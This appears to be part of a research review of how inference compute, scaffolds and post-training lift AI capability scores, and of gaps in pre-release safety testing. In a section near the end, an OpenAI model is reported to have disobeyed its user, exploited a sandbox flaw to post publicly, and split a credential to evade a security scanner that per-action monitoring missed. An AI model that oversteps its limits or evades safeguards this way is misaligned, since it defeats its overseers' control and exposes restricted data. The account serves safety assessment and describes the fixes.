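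On HealthBench, by contrast, models' scores levelled off within the usual 16,000 tokens, and a budget 600 times larger made almost no difference. The researchers suggest several reasons, including missing knowledge, an unsuitable scaffold or a limit in the automatic grading. Models also can't run a program to check whether their medical advice is good.

When McFadyen and colleagues split the token budget among ten separate attempts, the share of HealthBench questions with at least one good answer rose from 50% to 78%. But a patient would still have to know which answer was good. Even in single runs, models often reached a good answer and then replaced it with a worse one.

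Telling a model whether its answers are correct can matter as much as its compute budget. On Humanity's Last Exam, letting a model submit further answers added 25 points when the system told it whether each one was correct, and 9 points when it didn't. A programmer can get this feedback by running the code, but someone following a model's instructions in a laboratory may wait weeks to learn whether a step worked.

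Long tasks benefit more from longer attempts than from repeated ones. On SWE-Bench Pro, splitting the token budget among ten attempts did better than one long attempt only when the total reached at least 23 million tokens. Below that, each of the ten attempts ended too early. Newer models also gained less from separate attempts than older ones. An assessor who gives a model ten short attempts may therefore get a lower score than one who uses the same number of tokens for a single long attempt.

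McFadyen and colleagues regard their results as a lower bound because they used one simple scaffold for every test. They cite earlier studies by METR and AISI as evidence that tailoring the scaffold, or putting more effort into elicitation generally, can change a model's score substantially.

### One model in two harnesses

ARC-AGI-3, a set of turn-based puzzle games published by ARC Prize, is a clear example of the effect of software. The player gets no instructions and has to work out the rules and the goal by trying actions. The score depends on how few actions the player needs compared with people.

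ARC Prize ran OpenAI's flagship model on the same games in two harnesses, its term for scaffolds. It published both sets of results on the same day in September 2026, in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. The Standard harness is the same for every company's models and carries forward only the notes that the model writes. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning from one move to the next and uses compaction when the history grows long. ARC Prize repeated the test with several settings for how much the model reasons.

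| Reasoning effort | Score, Standard harness | Score, Provider Adapter | Cost, Standard harness (rounded) | Cost, Provider Adapter (rounded) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,000 | $17,000 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $41,000 | $19,000 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,000 | $21,000 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $50,000 | $23,000 |

The best scores, 62.7% and 99.9%, come from different effort settings, but the gap is about as large when both are at maximum. Greater spending can't explain the gap, because the higher-scoring runs cost less. On games that the model solved in both harnesses, the Provider Adapter runs used 49% fewer tokens. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Astra did better in the Provider Adapter with reasoning off than in the Standard harness with reasoning at maximum.

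OpenAI had already reported the likely cause in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026): the official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move and deleted the oldest part of a long history, so the model had to work out the game again each time. When OpenAI retained the reasoning and turned on compaction, the score of GPT-5.6 Sol, an older model than Astra, rose from 13.3% to 38.3% on the public games, with one-sixth of the output tokens. OpenAI has an interest in the higher score, but ARC Prize's own test of Astra supports the same explanation.

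These models were trained to keep their reasoning, and OpenAI's products let them do so. Much of the gap between the harnesses therefore comes from a limitation of the Standard harness, and an assessment that used it would have understated what ordinary customers could get from the models on release day. ARC Prize defends keeping both harnesses because the Standard harness allows a fair comparison between companies, while the Provider Adapter shows how well a model performs with the features designed for it. The Provider Adapter is the relevant test for an assessment of dangerous capabilities.

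Mixing the two produces bad comparisons. TNW acknowledges that its launch coverage compared Astra's 99.9% with 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol, though the lower score came from the Standard harness. Astra scored 62.7% in that harness. The gap between the models was still large, but more than a third of the apparent improvement came from the change of software.

Outside developers have built more elaborate systems for ARC-AGI-2, an earlier set of puzzles in which the solver infers a rule from a few examples. Johan Land's system scored 72.9% in February 2026. *Modality-Driven Search with Holistic Trace Judging for ARC-AGI-2* (2026) explains that the system generates candidate solutions in several ways, including text, code, images and extended reasoning. A judging model then compares the full reasoning behind the candidates, whereas many systems reduce each candidate to a score or a vote.

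Two months earlier, the best score ARC Prize had verified for a commercial model on its own was 37.6%, by Claude Opus 4.5 at $2.20 per puzzle. Stronger models came out in the meantime, so the difference is an upper estimate of what the software contributed.

### What carries over, and who can afford it

A scaffold built for one benchmark may not help much on other tasks. When the company Poetiq reported a high ARC-AGI-2 score for GPT-5.2 in its own system, without any special training of the model, an observer objected that the approach was specific to those puzzles. According to The Decoder, Poetiq replied that the solver is specialised but the larger system behind it is general. This is a serious objection to inferring danger from such scores. A tool that helps a model remember the rules of a game might also help it in a long intrusion, but only a test on a task similar to an intrusion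 can establish that.

Even within cybersecurity the gains differ. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026) compared attack exercises with exercises in investigating an attack, and found that more inference compute improved results on the attack exercises but had a different effect on the investigation exercises. AISI warns that METR's results suggest large compute budgets may not keep helping on every software task. It also notes that its practice networks are easier targets than real ones. The experiments with fixed weights offer little direct evidence about the size of the gain for biological or chemical weapons, where the outcome can depend on slow laboratory work that no program can check.

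The experiments do show that a low score at a small compute budget is weak evidence that a model lacks a capability. If scores are still rising at the largest budget tested, the highest score is only a lower bound on what the model can do. Even if scores have levelled off, they may rise again with a different scaffold, as Astra's results suggest.

The compute these methods need limits how widely people can use them. Ord calculates that if each task requires 100 times more inference compute, the same chips can run only a hundredth as many copies of the model. That matters little to an attacker with a single target. At AISI's limit of 50 million tokens, the average attempt cost about $10 and the most expensive less than $60. At that average price and the 30% success rate in AISI's illustration, an attacker would pay about $33 per success.

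The tester pays more because it has to cover many tasks and repeat each one. McFadyen and colleagues report a design with five attempts at each of 71 capture-the-flag tasks, which would cost around $3,500 per model at the same average per attempt. A large developer can afford this, but the bill grows with every new scaffold, checkpoint and type of danger. AISI is trying to reduce it by predicting the results of expensive runs from cheaper ones.

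## Experiments that train a finished model further

A developer can train a finished model further with reinforcement learning, which uses the model's own attempts, or with supervised fine-tuning, which uses examples that someone else supplies. Several research teams have tried both on openly available models, which makes it possible to compare scores before and after the extra training and to estimate how much compute it took.

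### Learning from checked attempts

The Chinese company DeepSeek has described its reinforcement learning in detail. Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1*, started from DeepSeek-V3-Base, a model that had completed only pre-training. They then repeated this cycle 10,400 times:

1. The model receives 32 questions with checkable answers, such as mathematics or programming problems, and writes 16 answers to each.
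2. A program compares each answer with the known result, or runs the code against tests. A correct answer earns a reward of 1 and a wrong one earns 0. There is a separate reward for using the required format.
3. The program compares each answer's reward with the rewards of the other answers to the same question.
4. The training process adjusts the weights to make above-average answers more likely and below-average answers less likely. A cap on each change, and a penalty for drifting too far from a recent copy of the model, keep the training stable.

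The third step uses this formula:

advantage = (reward − average reward of the 16 answers) / standard deviation of the 16 rewards

Suppose 4 of the 16 answers are correct, and ignore the reward for format. The average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Each correct answer has an advantage of about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6, so the update strongly favours whatever the correct answers had in common. If all 16 answers are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that question. It can learn only from questions it already answers correctly some of the time, though training on those may later help it answer harder ones.

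In supervised fine-tuning, the model instead learns to predict worked solutions written by people or another model. The model gets a training signal from every token, and the solutions can use methods it would never have tried. But this requires a supply of worked solutions, whereas reinforcement learning needs only questions and a way to check the answers.

### From DeepSeek-V3 to DeepSeek-R1

Guo and colleagues called the result of this training DeepSeek-R1-Zero. Its accuracy on the 2024 AIME mathematics exam rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Its answers grew much longer, though no one instructed it to write more, and words such as "wait" and "mistake" became five to seven times as common. The training made longer reasoning useful and the model then used more of it, so the gain combines the effects of new weights and more inference compute.

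R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed languages. To make DeepSeek-R1, the team went back to the base model and alternated fine-tuning with reinforcement learning. The table compares R1 with DeepSeek-V3, the chat model that DeepSeek built from the same base and released in December 2024, about a month before R1.

| Test | DeepSeek-V3 | DeepSeek-R1 |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | 39.2% | 79.8% |
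| LiveCodeBench (programming problems) | 36.2% | 65.9% |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 59.1% | 71.5% |
| SWE-bench Verified (repairing real software) | 42.0% | 49.2% |
| SimpleQA (obscure facts) | 24.9% | 30.1% |
| IF-Eval (following instructions on format) | 86.1% | 83.3% |

V3 had already been through its own post-training, which explains why it scored well above the base model's 15.6% on AIME. The table therefore compares two ways of post-training the same base model. The gains were largest in mathematics and programming contests, where a program can check an answer quickly, and much smaller in software repair. Guo and colleagues explain that they had done little reinforcement learning on software repair tasks because the tests take a long time to run.

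The extra training took 147,000 chip-hours on Nvidia H800s, worth $294,000 at the rental price the paper assumes. The base run took about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, based on the usual estimate of six operations per parameter per token, the 37 billion parameters the model uses for each token, and its 14.8 trillion training tokens. An H800 is rated at roughly 10^15 operations a second for 16-bit arithmetic, so 147,000 hours at that speed would come to 16% of the base run's compute.

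The real share was probably only a few percent, because chips run well below their rated speed when they generate text. The token counts also suggest a small share. R1-Zero wrote about 5.3 million answers in training, and even if every one had reached the length limit, they would have contained 1.4% as many tokens as pre-training. Learning from an answer takes more compute per token than pre-training, since the model must write the answer first, but not enough to change this conclusion. The 20% estimate that Erben and colleagues cited for R1 therefore looks high.

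Even with the full 16%, R1's total is about 3.8 × 10^24 FLOP, well below the EU's threshold of 10^25. Yet it matched OpenAI's o1 on AIME, where o1 scored 79.2%.

R1 was also less safe than V3 in DeepSeek's own tests. On 1,120 questions about crime, discrimination and other harms, an automated judge rated 17.6% of V3's answers and 25.2% of R1's unsafe. With DeepSeek's external filter, the figures fell to 5.3% for V3 and 8.5% for R1. These tests mainly measure whether a model will answer, rather than how much its answer would help. But Guo and colleagues acknowledge that better reasoning can also make a dangerous plan more workable. A safety assessment of V3 would have been a poor guide to R1's safety, even though R1 had the same base model and appeared only weeks later.

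### A thousand worked solutions

In *s1*, Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) looked for the least training that would turn an ordinary chat model into a reasoning model. They collected 59,029 difficult questions, mostly in mathematics, and had a Google Gemini model write out its reasoning and answer for each. They filtered these for quality, difficulty and variety, then fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, an open model from Alibaba, on the remaining 1,000. The fine-tuning took 26 minutes on 16 Nvidia H100 chips.

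They also added a simple control on inference compute, called budget forcing. When the model tries to stop reasoning, the software can block the stop and insert the word "Wait" so that the model continues. The software can also end the reasoning early.

| Model | Worked solutions used | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | none | 26.7% | 84.0% | 49.0% |
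| s1, fine-tuning only | 1,000 | 50.0% | 92.6% | 56.6% |
| s1 with budget forcing | 1,000 | 56.7% | 93.0% | 59.6% |
| Qwen2.5-32B trained on R1's outputs | 800,000 | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |

The AIME exam has only 30 problems, so these percentages represent 8 correct answers before fine-tuning, 15 after it and 17 with budget forcing. The improvement from fine-tuning is substantial and also appears on the larger tests, but the evidence that adding "Wait" helps is weaker. *It's Not That Simple. An Analysis of Simple Test-Time Scaling* (2025) found that the method's apparent scaling came mostly from cutting the reasoning short, because the score drops under a tight limit and recovers as the limit is relaxed. Inserting "Wait" gave inconsistent results, and the model sometimes switched back and forth between answers.

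The fine-tuning added no more than about 0.01% to the compute used in pre-training. Seven H100-hours at full speed would be about 2.5 × 10^19 FLOP. Pre-training a model of this size on even one trillion tokens would take about 1.9 × 10^23 FLOP, and Qwen2.5 was trained on trillions. This share and R1's are both far below one-third of the original compute, the proportion that EU guidance uses for modified models. These figures leave out the compute used to train Gemini, whose reasoning the smaller model was trained to copy.

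Muennighoff and colleagues think Qwen2.5 had already learned to reason from its pre-training data and the fine-tuning merely activated the ability. Two of their results support this. Only 53.6% of the 1,000 worked solutions reached the right answer, so the model probably learned a way of working from them more than new mathematics. Training on all 59,000 examples took 394 chip-hours but was not clearly better than training on the 1,000. Because so little data was enough, the fine-tuning looks like elicitation as Donoway and colleagues use the term.

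*Continually self-improving AI* (2026) draws the same conclusion from the same experiment, so it adds no independent support. The much higher score of the model trained on R1's outputs is harder to explain as elicitation alone. That model had 800 times as many examples and a different teacher, and the comparison can't separate their effects. According to *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026), the s1 team also tried a different teacher, replacing Gemini's reasoning with R1's in a later version, s1.1. When a better teacher appears, anyone with the weights of an older model can improve it again at very little cost.

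### New ability or easier access

Reinforcement learning might have the same limitation, making existing abilities easier to reach without adding new ones. In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested this by giving models many attempts at each problem and comparing coverage, the measure Brown and colleagues used, before and after reinforcement learning. The mathematics experiments used models with 7 to 32 billion parameters, and other experiments tested programming and questions about images.

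The trained models did better with one attempt, but the base models overtook them on every benchmark when given tens or hundreds of attempts. On Minerva, a mathematics test, the largest base model solved about 9 percentage points more problems than its trained version when each had 128 attempts. Another trained model led by nearly 30 points with few attempts but fell behind with more. Yue and colleagues conclude that the training made correct answers more frequent on problems the model could already solve, but removed some rare successes on others.

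Lucky guesses could account for part of this. Every AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses would have a 64% chance of including the right one. Yue and colleagues therefore read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest problems the models solved. They found at least one valid solution for 24 of the base model's 25 problems on an easier test, and for five of six on AIME, not counting one unclear case. The samples are small, but the programming results show the same pattern, and random guesses rarely pass a full set of software tests.

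DeepSeek's account of its base model also fits this view. The pre-training data contained a lot of mathematics and code, and many worked solutions, some written by OpenAI's models. Guo and colleagues say this let the base model produce plausible answers, from which reinforcement learning could pick out the good ones. *Elicitation, the simplest way to understand post-training*, from the newsletter Interconnects, makes the same argument more generally, noting that a few thousand problems used in reinforcement learning can improve a model's mathematics far more than millions of worked examples. So few problems would hardly be enough to teach a model the subject from scratch.

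None of this proves that reinforcement learning can't create an ability. Yue and colleagues limit their conclusion to current methods, and suggest that longer training or practice with tools might change it. One of their programming models had only 832 training steps, compared with R1-Zero's 10,400. In a longer run, a model could learn skills from easier problems that let it solve harder ones often enough to learn from those too. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) claims instead that training with a curriculum, an ordered progression of problems, can give a model abilities its base model lacks. According to Interconnects, post-training can teach new skills, but the hardest part is knowing when a skill is really new.

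If reinforcement learning only makes rare successes common, a tester could estimate its result in advance by giving the base model several hundred attempts at each task. Yue and colleagues use the base model's coverage over 256 attempts as a rough upper limit on what the trained model could achieve in one. A developer could run this test before post-training and use the result to plan its protections. The test would not reveal abilities that the training creates.

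Further training can still make a model more dangerous even if it adds no new abilities. For example, if an intrusion requires 20 steps in a row with no retries, a model that succeeds at each step half the time would complete about one attempt in a million. If training raises the rate to 95% per step, the model would complete more than a third. A test of single steps would detect the ability in both models, but only the trained one would be of much use to an attacker.

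The upper limit also doesn't hold when the model learns from a stronger model. Yue and colleagues found that distillation, unlike reinforcement learning, extended the range of problems a model could solve. Even after testing a base model very thoroughly, evaluators can't predict what it might learn from a teacher that doesn't exist yet.

### How large the stage has become

Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) estimates that until recently most language models used 100 times as much compute for pre-training as for post-training. That changed around September 2024, when developers found that reinforcement learning on reasoning could make good use of much more compute. Tripling post-training compute became at least as useful as tripling pre-training compute. The new methods let developers reach the same performance with about a tenth of the pre-training, though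 Epoch AI says this estimate is rough and depends on the benchmark.

Epoch AI illustrates the saving with GPT-4.5, an OpenAI model that relied heavily on pre-training. If its pre-training cost $200 million and its post-training $2 million, the new methods could match its performance with $20 million of pre-training and the same $2 million of post-training. OpenAI's next flagship, GPT-5, probably used less training compute than GPT-4.5 but outperformed it on tasks such as coding and search.

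OpenAI could in principle have applied the new methods to a model as large as GPT-4.5. Epoch AI thinks the company lacked the time, the compute for experiments and enough suitable training problems, and was under pressure from competitors to release something. Epoch AI expected the dip in training compute to be temporary and predicted that GPT-6 would use more than GPT-5, and probably more than GPT-4.5. It cites an estimate that post-training compute is growing tenfold every four months. At that rate, post-training that starts at 1% of pre-training compute would match pre-training within eight months, so the pace can't last long.

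Reports about xAI's Grok 4 suggest that some developers had already reached that point by mid-2025. Ord estimates that its post-training alone used around 10^26 FLOP, ten times the EU threshold. He says performance doesn't seem to have improved much as a result, possibly because of the "extreme inefficiency" of reinforcement learning in the largest models. He considers the evidence from Grok 4 inconclusive.

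Checking whether a final answer is right gives the model at most one bit of information, even if it wrote thousands of tokens to reach that answer. The 5.3 million answers in R1-Zero's training therefore yielded at most about 0.7 megabytes of information about correctness. Pre-training, by contrast, provides a signal from every token. The problem grows as tasks get longer, because the model may work for hours before it receives a single right-or-wrong result.

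Epoch AI's estimate appears to contradict Ord because the two concern different starting levels of post-training compute. When post-training is 1% of pre-training, tripling it adds about 2% to total compute, so even an inefficient method can be worthwhile. Once the two stages are equal, tripling post-training doubles the total, and the same improvement takes far more compute. Better methods could also make post-training more efficient. Yue and colleagues found that six popular reinforcement learning algorithms performed about equally well, and that all fell well short of what the base models could achieve over many attempts.

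R1 and s1 are examples of the improvements that worried Erben and colleagues. Both made large gains while adding very little to total training compute, and their methods are public.

### Amplification and distillation

Reinforcement learning took DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero, which plays the board game Go, far beyond its starting point. The system began with random weights, so it had no hidden ability to elicit. It improved by alternating between amplification, which uses extra inference compute to make the model play better, and distillation, which trains the model to play that well without the extra compute.

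As Ord describes it, the model looked at a position and predicted the best move and the likely winner. A search program called the model thousands of times to explore possible continuations, which produced much stronger moves than the model's first guess. Two copies of the model using this search played 25,000 games against each other. Training then adjusted the model so that its first guesses came closer to the moves the search had chosen, and its predictions of the winner came closer to the actual results. The cycle then repeated, with the improved model guiding the search.

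AlphaGo Zero overtook AlphaGo Lee, the version that beat the champion Lee Sedol, after 36 hours of training, and after 72 hours it beat AlphaGo Lee by 100 games to none. It stopped improving after 40 days and 29 million games, or about 1,160 cycles. Its rating on Elo, the scale used to rank chess and Go players, was then 5,185, compared with 3,739 for AlphaGo Lee and the low 3,000s for the best human players. Without search, the final model was rated 3,055, about the level of a professional. Distillation had therefore given the model a great deal of skill, but the inference compute used in play made the full system more than 2,000 points stronger.

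The same cycle would be a serious problem for pre-deployment assessment if it worked for language models, because each round could take much less time than a new pre-training run. Ord cites reports that OpenAI may have used many runs of o1 to generate training data for o3. But he had not seen any company succeed with repeated rounds, and thinks this is a reason for caution about the cycle's promise. The cycle might also work only in fields such as mathematics and programming.

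DeepSeek published something close to a single round. After one stage of reinforcement learning, Guo and colleagues had the model answer each question several times and kept the correct answers. They then fine-tuned the base model again on about 600,000 of those answers and 200,000 examples of other kinds. The score on AIME rose from 74.0% to 78.1%, and a final stage of reinforcement learning brought it to 79.8%. The new model still reasoned at length, so the round didn't compress slow reasoning into quick answers as AlphaGo Zero's training did.

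The rules of Go also determine who has won, so every game can be scored correctly. For writing and other open-ended work, Guo and colleagues had to use a second model to score the answers. When they trained too long against that score, the score kept rising while the model's results on programming problems fell.

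## Observation of released models and their later versions

DeepSeek published enough about R1 to show which base model it came from and how the company trained it. The companies behind the most capable commercial models seldom do this. Evidence about updates to their models comes from outside testers, safety reports and the companies' own accounts of what went wrong. This evidence rarely isolates a single change, but it concerns models that people use.

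### Two checkpoints of Claude Mythos Preview

The clearest case is Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, which AISI tested on The Last Ones, a practice network with a 32-step attack. AISI published its first results in April 2026, in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. The model was the first to complete the whole attack, and did so in 3 of 10 attempts, each limited to 100 million tokens. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. It failed to complete Cooling Tower, a second practice network that includes industrial control systems, because it got stuck in that network's ordinary computer systems.

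AISI then received a newer checkpoint. In May it reported in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* that this version had completed The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower in 3 of 10. It concluded that a later version of the same model can change AISI's estimate of what the best AI systems can do.

Ten attempts per checkpoint are too few to show that the two checkpoints differ on The Last Ones. If they were equally good and the nine successes fell at random among the 20 attempts, the newer checkpoint would get six or more of them 18% of the time, and a gap at least this large in either direction would appear 37% of the time. The 95% confidence interval for the true success rate is 7% to 65% for 3 successes in 10, and 26% to 88% for 6 in 10. To have a good chance of detecting a real rise from 30% to 60%, AISI would have needed more than 40 attempts with each checkpoint.

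The results on Cooling Tower make it more likely that the difference between the checkpoints is real. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reports that every other model scored 0 of 10 on that network. If that includes the earlier Mythos checkpoint, two equally good checkpoints would produce a combined gap this large about 7% of the time. That is suggestive but falls short of the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance.

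Epoch AI also combined about fifteen cybersecurity benchmarks into one index. Most of them test the ability to write exploits, programs that take advantage of a known flaw. On this index, the newer version of Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead, and the earlier Mythos checkpoint was very close to GPT-5.5. The two Mythos checkpoints may therefore have been around four months of ordinary progress apart, although the uncertainty is large.

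According to Epoch AI, the weaker version of Mythos Preview was an early internal checkpoint, and the stronger one was the version that Anthropic gave on 7 April to its partners in Project Glasswing, a programme for securing important software. If so, AISI first tested a weaker version than the one Anthropic released, and the model didn't improve after its release. The partners would also have been using the stronger version for several weeks before AISI published results for it. AISI says only that it received a newer checkpoint after its first post.

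The two versions also confused the public debate. Some commentators argued that Mythos Preview was no better than GPT-5.5 at cyber tasks. Epoch AI points out that some of the benchmark results came from the early checkpoint, for which the claim was about right.

### Deep research

On 2 February 2025 OpenAI launched deep research, a ChatGPT feature that searches the web for 5 to 30 minutes and then writes a report. It used an early version of o3, a then unreleased reasoning model, which OpenAI had trained further with reinforcement learning on browsing tasks. Subscribers to the expensive Pro plan got it first.

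At the launch, OpenAI did not publish a system card, its usual report on a model's safety tests. *We're in Deep Research*, a commentary from the time, criticized the company for not explaining why. OpenAI had published a card for o3-mini, a smaller model, two days earlier.

The next day, OpenAI said in a note added to *Introducing deep research* that it had tested the model and rated it a medium risk, and that it would publish a system card when it extended access to the cheaper Plus plan. It did both on 25 February, 23 days after the launch. In the meantime, it had also opened the feature to Pro users in the United Kingdom, Switzerland and the European Economic Area.

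OpenAI's *Deep Research System Card* (2025) describes the first model that the company rated medium risk in cybersecurity. Several biology tests also indicated that OpenAI's models were "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices create known biological threats, a capability that would have put them in the high category. OpenAI's policy at the time did not allow it to release models rated above medium. OpenAI says it ran its main safety tests before the launch, but for 23 days afterwards outsiders had little more than the overall rating to go on.

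The card also shows how a new tool can raise a score without adding much capability. OpenAI ran the final model on more than 100 capture-the-flag exercises, with and without web access. It counted an exercise as solved if at least one of 12 attempts succeeded. For the runs with web access, it also calculated the single-attempt success rate.

| Level of exercise | Solved in 12 attempts, no web access | Solved in 12 attempts, web access | Single attempts, web access | Single attempts, web access, leaks removed |
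|---|---|---|---|---|
| High school | 82% | 92% | 62.9% | 59.1% |
| College | 55% | 91% | 56.8% | 39% |
| Professional | 47% | 70% | 29.6% | 17.7% |

The model solved 55% of the college exercises without web access and 91% with it, but the exercises were public and the model had often found published solutions or hints. After OpenAI removed those attempts, the two success rates were within the margin of error of each other. Web access did help on a set of unpublished virology questions, because it let the model find useful background, though not the answers.

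The further training seems to have mattered more. Even without web access, deep research scored nearly three times as high as o1 on the college exercises. The comparison is rough because o1 was tested on a slightly older version, which may have lowered its score. OpenAI described all these results as a lower bound.

OpenAI has since changed what the name "deep research" covers. In April 2025 it added a lighter version that runs on o4-mini. In July 2025 it combined deep research with Operator, an agent that controls a web browser, to make ChatGPT agent, and published the *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) on the same day. In February 2026 it let users connect deep research to outside applications.

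### Releases without their own safety report

Developers have been inconsistent about which later versions and high-compute modes get their own report.

| Release | What changed | Safety report on that version |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 (April 2025) | new models, stronger at programming | none by the day after launch |
| Gemini 2.5 Deep Think (August 2025) | a high-compute version of Gemini 2.5 | its own model card |
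| GPT-5.2-Codex | a version of GPT-5.2 optimised for programming | an addendum to the GPT-5.2 card |
| Gemini 3 Deep Think upgrade (February 2026) | much higher benchmark scores | none at release, though Google promised test results |
| GPT-5.4 Pro (2026) | probably more inference compute for GPT-5.4 Thinking | none of its own |

AllSides (2025), carrying a TechCrunch article, quotes OpenAI's explanation for not publishing a report on GPT-4.1, which is that it "is not a frontier model". When CyberScoop asked for more detail, OpenAI pointed to its policy, which focuses on new or updated deployments that could plausibly reach a danger threshold its existing safeguards don't address. This is a reasonable way to save effort if the company has already assessed a stronger model. But it relies on the company's judgement that an update is unlikely to cross a threshold, and outsiders can't check that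 judgement without a report.

Google gave a similar answer about Gemini 3 Deep Think, as the AI writer Zvi Mowshowitz describes in *Gemini 3.1 Pro Aces Benchmarks, I Suppose*. After correcting an earlier statement, Google said the upgrade's greater capability did not trigger its safety policy's requirements. It said it had run extra safety tests anyway and would share them shortly. Nathan Calvin, a critic Mowshowitz quotes, objected that companies that publish nothing may avoid the scrutiny that more open companies receive.

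A missing report doesn't prove that a developer ran no tests. When Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro without a model card in 2025, a spokesperson told the magazine Fortune that the company had tested the model before release and would publish a report. A week later Google still hadn't published one, according to Fortune's *Google Gemini 2.5 Pro missing model card* (2025). Unlike some of the releases in the table, this was a new model, so delays aren't limited to updates.

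*The current SOTA model was released without safety evals* argues that GPT-5.4 Pro was probably the best model available for many dangerous tasks, including biological research and cyberattacks, and that OpenAI had released it without any safety evaluation that the authors could find. They later added a correction saying that OpenAI's Pro models had lacked their own system cards since at least o3-pro, and that these models were probably the corresponding Thinking models with more inference compute and a more elaborate scaffold.

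If the correction is right, OpenAI had assessed the weights, and its *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) describes protections for a high level of cybersecurity capability. It is unclear how much more the model could do in the configuration sold to Pro customers. AISI's results at different token budgets suggest that the difference could be large for cyber tasks, though AISI did not test this product.

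Other updates did get their own assessments. In the *Addendum to GPT‑5.2 System Card*, OpenAI attributed "significantly stronger cybersecurity capabilities" to GPT-5.2-Codex but judged that it did not reach the high level. The next version, GPT-5.3-Codex, was the first that OpenAI treated as high in cybersecurity. OpenAI published the *GPT‑5.3‑Codex System Card* (2026) when it launched the model on 5 February. Anyone relying on the earlier assessment would have missed the change of category.

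Google, too, treated an earlier high-compute mode differently from the 2026 upgrade. It published a *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card* (2025), dated 1 August, which included a comprehensive safety review, according to The Decoder's *Google upgrades Gemini with Deep Think and flags early warning risks*. The model Google sold to the public was a faster variant of one that had won a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, and it performed at bronze level. Google gave the medal-winning version, which needed hours for its problems, only to selected mathematicians and researchers.

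### A model that kept working

New problems can also appear when people use a model for longer tasks than its assessment covered. OpenAI described such a case in July 2026 in *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models*. The internal model was designed to work on its own for very long periods and had recently disproved a conjecture in geometry. OpenAI gave a limited number of staff monitored access to it, and then found behaviour that its existing pre-deployment tests had not captured.

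In one example, the model was working on a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. Its user had told it to post the results only to Slack, the company's internal messaging service, but it followed the contest's instructions to submit them to the public site GitHub. OpenAI had confined the model to a sandbox, a restricted computing environment meant to block outside access. After about an hour, the model found a flaw in the sandbox and posted its result, whereas earlier models had given up.

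In another case, a security scanner blocked the model from using an access credential. The model split the credential into two disguised pieces and rejoined them when its program ran, so the scanner never scanned the whole credential. The model stated, both to the user and in its reasoning, that it was doing this to get past the scanner. OpenAI's monitoring checked actions individually, and each step could look acceptable on its own.

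OpenAI paused access and turned the incidents into new tests. It trained the model to retain instructions better during long tasks, and built a monitor that reviews the whole sequence of actions and can stop a session. When OpenAI reran a small set of the earlier cases, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and it judged the ones they missed to be low in severity. After restoring limited access, it saw no serious evasion of the safeguards for several weeks.

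This account comes entirely from OpenAI and includes no figures for how often the failures occurred or how many the monitor caught. Much of the problem also concerned the model's willingness to break restrictions rather than a rise in capability. Still, its persistence let it find a security flaw that earlier models had not found, and a shorter test could easily have missed this. The new assessment came only after people inside the company had begun using the model.

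The pause could not reverse the method's spread. OpenAI quickly closed the public submission, but other contestants had already seen the method and used it in their own entries. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 also adopted the method when another company tested the model on the same contest.

### How much of the gain comes from longer reasoning

These cases show that later versions and longer runs can matter, but they don't separate the effect of further training from that of inference compute. In *Evidence that Recent AI Gains are Mostly from Inference-Scaling* (October 2025), Ord tried to separate the two using public benchmark results. He compared Anthropic's reasoning model Claude Sonnet 3.7 with the October 2024 version of Sonnet 3.5, which he assumed was the base for 3.7's reinforcement learning.

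Ord plotted the reasoning model's scores against the logarithm of the number of tokens it produced and drew a straight line through the points. He used the line to estimate what the reasoning model would score with only as many tokens as the older model had used. He attributed any advantage over the older model at that token count to training, and the rest of the improvement to longer reasoning.

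| Test | Gain from training, same tokens (points) | Gain from longer reasoning (points) | Share from longer reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH level 5 (hard competition problems) | 6 | 28 | 82% |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 9 | 15 | 63% |
| OTIS Mock AIME (practice mathematics exam) | 4 | 45 | 92% |

On the MATH problems, the longer reasoning used up to 30 times as many tokens, making each answer up to 30 times as expensive. A tester who limited Sonnet 3.7 to its predecessor's token count would have seen an improvement of 4 to 9 points on these tests, while a customer who let it reason at length would have seen an improvement of 24 to 49 points.

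Anson Ho and Arden Berg of Epoch AI had earlier suggested, using the same data, that training and longer reasoning each accounted for about half of the gain. They estimated the effect of training by turning off the reasoning model's hidden reasoning. Even then, the model wrote answers about twice as long as the older model's, so some of the gain they credited to training came from extra tokens. Ord's method corrects for the difference in length.

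Ord's estimate covers only one pair of models from one company, on three tests of mathematics and science. The straight line is least reliable on the mock AIME exam, where scores were close to one end of the scale, but he reports that a curved line would still give training the smaller share. If Sonnet 3.7 started from a better base model than he assumes, reinforcement learning contributed even less than he estimates.

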